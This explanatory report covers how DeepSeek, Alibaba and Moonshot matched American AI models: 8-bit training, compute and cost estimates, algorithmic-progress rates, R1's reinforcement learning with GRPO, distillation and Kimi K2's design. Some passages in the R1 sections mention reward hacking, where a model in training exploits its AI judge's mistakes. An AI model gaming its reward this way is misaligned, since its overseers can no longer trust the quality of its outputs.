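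One way DeepSeek reduced computing was to use 8 bits per number for most multiplications in training, instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles their speed. But an 8-bit format can represent few distinct values. When a large group of numbers shares one scale, a single very big number stretches the scale and the small numbers lose precision. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of weights.

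The H800 also rounds too much when it adds up long series of 8-bit products. In one of DeepSeek's trials, this caused errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

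The other technique reduced the time chips spent waiting for data. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly had to move between chips. Communication took about as long as computation, so chips doing one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into chunks and has each chip send the data for one chunk while it computes another.

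The connections within a machine carried 160 gigabytes a second, but those between machines carried only 50. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four machines over the slower connections, then used the faster ones to pass it to the right chips within each machine. On every chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handled this communication instead of doing training calculations.

### Training compute

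For V3, the rule of six operations per parameter per token applies only to the parameters that process each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI arrives at almost the same figure and gives estimates for some American models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 6 times |
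| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | – |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 103 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 10 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 1.4 times |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the closest match to V3 in ability, but its computing figure is also the least certain. GPT-4 was weaker than V3, while Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were stronger. The comparison with Grok 3 overstates V3's efficiency, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 as probably inefficient for its size.

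The last row is the best evidence that DeepSeek's efficiency was not unique. Eight months after V3, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored about as high as DeepSeek-R1 on Epoch's index and took only slightly more computing.

### The $5.6 million figure

News reports often gave the cost of V3 as $5.6 million. This is the number of chip-hours DeepSeek used, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

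| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is plausible. With 2,048 chips, pretraining would have taken 54 days, and each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second, which is well within what an H800 can do. Outsiders can check the size of the model by downloading it, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's own report for the number of training tokens.

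People often missed how little the figure covers. DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, methods and data. The report describes some of these experiments, including trials of multi-token prediction, load balancing and 8-bit arithmetic on models about the size of V2. By the six-operations rule, those trials alone used about a sixth as much computing as the final run, and DeepSeek must have run many others. *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs.

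The table also omits salaries, which Epoch AI puts at $100,000 to $200,000 a year for a junior DeepSeek researcher. It has no entry for training the internal R1 model that supplied some of V3's post-training data. DeepSeek reports no failures during the final run, but the total would not include any earlier attempts that were abandoned.

Another expense was the chips, which DeepSeek had in its own cluster. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), cites a report that the company had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation and values them at about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost some $40 million. DeepSeek could reuse them for other models, so only part of that cost should be counted toward V3, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have repeated the project.

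V3's training cost is best compared with the cost of one American training run. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. This fits Epoch's estimate that the model took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $44 million at V3's cost per operation. GPT-4, at a reported $78 million, cost 14 times as much as V3. These differences are large, but far smaller than the one between $6 million and billions that was cited in early 2025, which compared one training run with a company's whole budget.

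### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei argues that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected by the end of 2024. Models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training, and better methods lower the cost of reaching each level of ability. He says that leading companies regularly find small improvements worth about 1.2 times as much computing, sometimes medium ones worth about twice as much, and occasionally one worth ten times as much. In 2020 his team estimated that such improvements together were worth 1.68 times as much computing each year. By 2025 he guessed that the figure was about four times.

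His calculation for V3 goes like this.

1. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. At fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet. He puts the difference at a factor of two in computing, which he considers generous to V3.
3. A cost about eight times lower would therefore be normal.

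Because the actual saving was no larger than that, he calls V3 "on-trend at best". He still credits DeepSeek with real innovations, especially in handling the memory used for attention and in taking mixture of experts further. To him, the new part was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, because DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was defending export controls against the charge that V3 had made them pointless. His result also depends on two judgements that favour it. The first is the time allowed for the saving. A fourfold saving would need a full year, but he elsewhere describes V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The second is his view that V3 was clearly worse than Sonnet, whereas Epoch later scored it three points above Sonnet's June version.

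With Epoch's eightfold difference in compute and a gap of seven to ten months, the implied rate of progress is:

| How good V3 was | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Worse than Sonnet by a factor of two in compute | 5- to 11-fold |
| As good as Sonnet | 12- to 35-fold |

Both rates are higher than Amodei's fourfold, so V3 was ahead of the trend he estimated in January 2025, unless Epoch's speculative figure for Sonnet is much too high. But later research suggests that methods were improving faster than he estimated, so V3 may not have been ahead of the real trend.

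### How fast the compute needed falls

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a roughly threefold yearly gain for 2012 to 2023. That is close to the best-known historical estimate, which Anson Ho and others made in 2024 from hundreds of language models. Their central figure was 2.7-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a plausible range equivalent to 1.8- to 6.4-fold. The data end before V3 and cover only pretraining.

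A later study by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses the method behind Epoch's capability index. It assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because within a family the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. This gave k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six a year. The weak point is k. Depending on which Llama family they used, the answer ranged from fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty was from no improvement to fiftyfold.

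Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effect of methods that everyone shares from the effect of those particular to each company. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and one test, MMLU-Pro. Shared methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. DeepSeek's own advantage over small developers was another factor of 2.3. That was modest next to the 60-fold advantage they found for Microsoft, which makes very efficient small models, though it is an average over DeepSeek's models and V3 may have done better. Within a single company, even after allowing for release dates, a model near the top of the range used its compute about 40 times more efficiently than one near the bottom. A single efficient model such as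 V3 is therefore weak evidence that its developer knows something others don't.

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence again in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

These studies mostly describe progress at the frontier, but DeepSeek was catching up, which may be easier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on data written by stronger models. Aaron Scher measured catch-up progress separately in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). He estimated how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Critics replied that individual results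 ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, that newer models may have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more when they answer. Scher's own overall guess was 20-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in compute needed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
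| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3-fold | – |
| Amodei, January 2025 | A guess from inside a leading company | About 4-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, excluding distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with an existing model | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

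In October 2026, Tadepalli still found the estimates differing by a factor of ten. The lowest would make V3 exceptional, while estimates of tenfold or more would put it about on trend. It seems more likely that V3 was about on trend, because the low estimates leave out post-training and the advantages of being a follower.

### Why methods improved so quickly

If compute needs really fall tenfold a year, V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain such a large gain.

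Part of the answer may be that some improvements save more computing in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Most of these saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than nine-tenths. Most of the progress they could explain came from two other changes: the transformer, the attention-based design of 2017 that nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, published in 2022. Both save more as the compute grows. This result is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but if it holds, much of what looks like steady invention came from applying a few ideas on a larger scale, and those ideas were published where DeepSeek could read them.

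The other likely cause is better data. Developers have moved from raw web text towards carefully filtered text and material written by other models. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. DeepSeek published much less about its data than about its design, so the best-documented techniques may not be the ones that saved the most computing. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that V3's training text contained more mathematics and programming than V2's, more languages and fewer repetitions, but it doesn't say exactly where the text came from.

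### What falling costs mean for a follower

At these rates, a follower can catch up for much less money by waiting. A training run that cost $44 million would cost about $15 million a year later if methods improved threefold, $7 million if they improved sixfold and $4 million if they improved tenfold. The follower can get these savings without theft, as long as it invents or reads about methods as good as those in general use.

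The same arithmetic gives a rough independent catch-up time. If the leader uses R times as much compute as the follower, and compute needs fall by a factor of g each year, then

years to catch up = log R / log g

A follower with an eighth of the leader's compute, as V3 had relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would need 23 months to catch up if training efficiency improved threefold a year, 14 months at sixfold, 11 at tenfold and 8 at twentyfold. DeepSeek took seven to ten months by Amodei's count.

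The rate of progress doesn't show where a follower got its methods, since a stolen technique would lower its costs just as much. But the techniques in V3's report are either DeepSeek's own or extensions of published work, such as multi-token prediction, which builds on a paper from earlier in 2024. The report also explains the problems that each technique solved on DeepSeek's chips, and those solutions would be hard to copy from a company that used different chips.

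Falling costs don't bring a follower to the frontier, however, because leading companies get the same savings and, as Amodei stresses, spend them on better models instead of cheaper ones. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, and compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. By the time DeepSeek released V3, o1 was already well ahead.

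## How the first reasoning model was reproduced within months

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Eleven weeks later Alibaba had a model that outscored o1-preview on a mathematics contest, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 overtook o1-preview on Epoch's index. DeepSeek also published its method, so OpenAI's approach was exclusive for just over four months.

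Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as one of the methods that would get American companies past the data wall and leave China behind. Unless there was an undiscovered theft, he was wrong about this method. But Chinese companies took longer to match OpenAI's next models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and the first Chinese model to score higher came out in January 2026.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

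OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the general approach. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer. In training, the model learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

Two graphs showed how well this worked by plotting o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, against the amount of computing used, on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning, and also as the model used more for each answer. On the 2024 contest, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview solved 45%, and the full version of o1, which OpenAI had not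 yet released, solved 74%.

OpenAI did not reveal the learning algorithm, the scoring method, the training problems or the amount of computing power. It also hid the chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. Its reasons for this included user experience, the wish to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning and "competitive advantage". The announcement did include a few full examples of o1-preview's reasoning.

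### The first responses

| Release | Model | Developer | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | R1-Lite preview | DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 2.5 months |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.3 months |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | About 4 months |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5.4 months |

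QwQ-32B-Preview only partly matched o1-preview. It solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems, more than o1-preview, but only 54.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5, cited in *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), is subtitled "Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs", so Moonshot had taken the same general approach as DeepSeek.

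The last row shows that American companies needed months as well. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out five weeks after R1.

### Rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. It took the base version of V3, which had only been pretrained, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program scored each attempt by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. It gave the model no examples of good reasoning and did not score the reasoning itself.

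This made the hidden text of o1's reasoning less important to OpenAI's rivals. They needed to see it to imitate it, but training with checkable rewards required only problems with known answers.

DeepSeek decided against using a second AI model to judge answers to reasoning problems because, in long training runs, a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, a failure known as reward hacking. It relied instead on simple checks, which work only for some tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because it had no easy way to tell whether a proof was correct.

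### Group relative policy optimisation

The learning algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares several answers to the same question.

1. The model writes a group of G answers. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The program gives each answer i a reward r_i.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

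A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the question is how many divisors 360 has, and the model writes four answers. The correct answer is 24.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 |

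The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. If two of the four answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

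For each question, GRPO adjusts the weights to increase

(1/G) × Σ [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ]

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. If an update makes the correct answer 10% more likely, its term rises from 1.73 to 1.91. The clip function holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round does not raise the objective any further. The last term, D_i, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set this term's weight, β, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

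An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This model is usually about as large as the one in training, so it adds a great deal of memory and computing. Predicting the reward is also hard when answers are long, because the main model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO therefore saved money and effort, but a rival could probably have built a reasoning model without it.

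### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The first version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers.

The model's answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning the model discovered for itself. But part of the improvement came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens after step 8,200, when accuracy and length both jumped.

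R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at ordinary requests. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages.

1. It collected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the V3 base model on thousands of these examples.
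2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It trained the V3 base model again on this larger set.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. AI models judged these qualities, so DeepSeek used their scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps to limit reward hacking.

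| Version | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Nearly all of R1's mathematical ability was already present in R1-Zero. The later stages mostly made the model pleasant to use.

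### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, using scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | Skill | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
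| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, the subjects where a program can check the answers. It was behind in science and far behind in factual recall. The mathematics scores do not seem to come from memorised problems. On AIME 2025, a contest held too late to be in R1's training data, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

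R1 had improved less at practical software work. Tests on real software take a long time to run, which slows reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek had done little of it there. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

DeepSeek puts the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, using the same assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour as for V3.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
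| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This is about 5% of the cost of training V3, which the table leaves out. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. The table also leaves out the cost of trial runs on a smaller model and of methods that failed. Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including V3, took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, but its figure for o1 is speculative.

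### Why it took only months

Before OpenAI's announcement in September 2024, companies could not be sure that spending much more on reinforcement learning would keep improving a language model's reasoning. OpenAI's graphs showed that it would, which removed a large risk for its rivals. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which others put more effort into a goal once one company's success has shown that it is within reach.

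OpenAI's announcement did not explain how to build a reasoning model, and DeepSeek tried some methods that failed. It tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing one and was used in the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. OpenAI's secrecy therefore probably delayed DeepSeek, though by no more than the four months the work took in all.

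DeepSeek also had a head start from its own research. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, seven months before o1-preview. Training with GRPO raised a small model's score on the MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gain was modest, but DeepSeek now had a working algorithm and people who knew how to use it.

It is hard to say how much DeepSeek owed to OpenAI's announcement and how much to this earlier work. One experiment that might help is DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1-preview came out or only chose a model from before that date. If DeepSeek ran it before, it had found the main idea independently. It probably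 ran it afterward, because it said it wanted a model that could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. That purpose is also relevant to the separate charge that R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs.

The strength of the base model mattered at least as much as the algorithm. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models' answers grew longer and more repetitive without getting much better on AIME. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and best on the strongest. After similar training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47% on AIME 2024, while R1-Zero reached 77.9%.

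The advantage formula helps explain this. The model learns from a group of answers only if at least one is right and at least one is wrong. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%, and most of the computing is wasted. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. Alibaba had trained it specifically for mathematics, so it probably got more of the problems right to begin with.

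Finally, the reasoning training was short. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 in about 80 more hours. Epoch AI argues that a company that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. DeepSeek avoided most of that delay because it could add reasoning training to a base model it was building anyway.

### The comparison with AlphaFold 2

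AlphaFold 2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. As with o1, the team knew the problem was solvable and had a rough idea of the approach. They had fewer resources than DeepSeek, which may be why they took longer and did not quite match the original.

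These two cases can't show how long secrets usually last. People remember them because the reproduction was fast, and a method that nobody reproduced would attract less attention. GPT-4, by contrast, stayed ahead of Chinese models for 14 months. Much of its advantage came from the scale of its training, which a rival could not repeat in a few weeks on 512 chips. A secret probably won't last long when testing it takes few resources and rivals already have everything else they need.

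### How long o1 and o3 stayed ahead

The full o1 stayed ahead of Chinese models for longer than o1-preview had, and OpenAI's next model, o3, stayed ahead even longer. Epoch AI measured the lag between the two countries using data up to December 2025 and found that no Chinese model had passed o3. Its September 2026 scores show that one has since.

| OpenAI model | Announcement | Release | First Chinese model with a higher score | Months after release | Months after announcement |
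|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking (July 2025) | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 | 13.2 |

The lag increases less with Epoch's one-point tolerance, from 5.3 months for o1 to 6.7 for o3. Kimi K2.5's lead over o3 is also only about a point, well within the margin of error.

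The last column probably overstates the delay, because OpenAI may have improved the models between announcement and release. The full o1, for example, solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems in September 2024 and 79% in December. But the release dates understate the delay, since OpenAI had a version of o3 at least four months before customers could use it.

The basic method can't explain why o3 stayed ahead for so long, because DeepSeek had published a working recipe three months before o3's release. A developer with that recipe still has to find many more problems with checkable answers, build software environments where a model can practise, and pay for longer training. Epoch AI expects followers to need this work even if they also train on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI may also have had unpublished methods, but no public evidence shows how much of o3's lead came from them.

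## What published research and open weights passed on

DeepSeek had released its models and described its methods, so Alibaba and Moonshot AI could download much of what they needed to follow it. Chinese developers had started from American work, especially Meta's Llama models, but by 2025 they were also learning a great deal from one another. In 2026 an American start-up trained a model partly on text written by a Chinese model.

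Open publication helps followers catch up most when the leader already knows what they are publishing. It doesn't automatically help them catch up, because the leading American companies could read the same papers.

### From Llama to Qwen

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes Alibaba's first Qwen models as a modified version of Meta's LLaMA. The team built the vocabulary, the list of tokens into which a model splits text, by adding common Chinese characters and words to one that OpenAI had published. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, beat the Llama 2 model of similar size but trailed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

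By April 2025 Alibaba had overtaken Meta. In Alibaba's own tests of the models before post-training, its largest Qwen3 model beat Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on most benchmarks with little more than half as many parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits many of its methods to published work.

| Part of Qwen3 | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Saves memory by sharing keys and values among attention heads | Google, 2023 |
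| Rotary position embedding | Marks the order of the tokens | Zhuiyi Technology (China), 2021 |
| QK-Norm | Keeps attention scores stable during training | Google, 2023 |
| Fine-grained experts | Divides a layer into many small experts | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Global-batch load balancing | Spreads work among the experts | Alibaba, 2025 |
| YaRN | Extends the model to longer texts | Nous Research (United States) and others, 2023 |
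| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, 2024 |

Ideas moved in both directions between China and the United States. Google and Meta had adopted rotary position embedding, which was developed in China, before Alibaba built its first Qwen model. Chinese companies also used each other's research. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm and described this in a report a month before DeepSeek released R1.

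### Training data made by earlier models

Alibaba trained its first Qwen models on up to 3 trillion tokens, Qwen2 on 7 trillion, Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion and Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Aschenbrenner had counted model-written training data among the secret methods he expected to get American companies past the data wall. Alibaba did this openly, using each generation of Qwen to prepare text for the next.

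According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used Qwen2 models in three ways.

1. They scored the quality of existing text, so that Alibaba could filter out the worst.
2. They sorted text by subject. Alibaba then cut back on online shopping, social media and entertainment, and added more science and technology.
3. They wrote new text on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which other models checked.

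Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to prepare training data for Qwen3. A version that can read images extracted text from PDFs and similar documents, and another version cleaned up that text, producing trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 models also wrote trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and computer code. Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and other properties, then tested different mixtures on small models.

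A rival can learn the process from these reports. They don't include the text, but the rival can download Qwen2.5 models and use them to make similar text.

Moonshot used a language model to reword existing text in different styles, an approach inspired by a published method called WRAP, and tested how much this helped. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Kimi K2 trained ten times on the same wiki articles answered 23.8% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. A version trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9%.

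Qwen3's largest model took less compute to train than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B, despite using more data. By the six-operations rule, it took 6 × 22 billion parameters per token × 36 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.4 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, had taken about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Qwen3 beat it on all 15 of Alibaba's tests. Much of the reduction in compute came from mixture of experts. With the same training data, Alibaba's mixture-of-experts models matched its dense ones while using a fifth as many parameters per token.

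### Small models taught by large ones

Alibaba put only two of the eight Qwen3 models through its full post-training process. This included reinforcement learning with GRPO on just 3,995 problems, which raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The other six models learned from the two large ones in two stages.

In the first stage, the small model trained on answers that the large models had written. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers, and a large model supplied its probabilities for what should come next at each point. Training then reduced the difference between the two models' probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

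D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token v. Suppose there are only two candidates. If the small model gives them 60% and 40% and the large model gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. D is zero when the models agree. The small model gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives it one reward for a whole answer.

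Alibaba compared the second stage with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already completed the first.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Followed by learning from the large model's probabilities | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Learning from the large model gave the better result with a tenth of the chip-hours, not counting those used to train the large model. Alibaba also found that it let the small model solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. The evidence for this second finding is thin, because the gain was about three percentage points on each contest, or one extra problem out of 30.

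Outsiders can use an open-weight model as a teacher in the same way. Anyone who runs the model can see the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which a company that sells only finished answers doesn't reveal. Training a student model to match those probabilities is simple only if the two models share a vocabulary, but a developer can always train on the written answers. The student probably can't get far beyond its teacher's level, so open weights are more useful for catching up with the best open model than for reaching the frontier.

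### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 less than seven months after DeepSeek-V3 and used almost the same design.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts to choose from in each layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

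Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer who worked on K2, explained in a post on a Chinese question-and-answer site why the company used DeepSeek's design. Moonshot had tested many alternatives, and none beat it. K2 was already a risk because it was larger and used a new training algorithm, so the company did not want to add an unproven architecture. Moonshot also had a tight budget and thought it could afford little more than V3's running costs.

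Moonshot made only modest changes. It used more experts because it found in experiments that V3's ratio of experts needed 1.15 times as much training compute as K2's to reach the same quality. It halved the number of attention heads because keeping them all would have required 83% more computing to process long texts and reduced prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

The new training algorithm also began with published work. Most developers used AdamW to adjust a model's weights. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and others published an alternative, Muon, and Moonshot found that it produced better models from the same data and computing. But Muon caused a problem in larger models with attention scores, which set how strongly one token draws on another. Some scores grew past 1,000, high enough that training can collapse.

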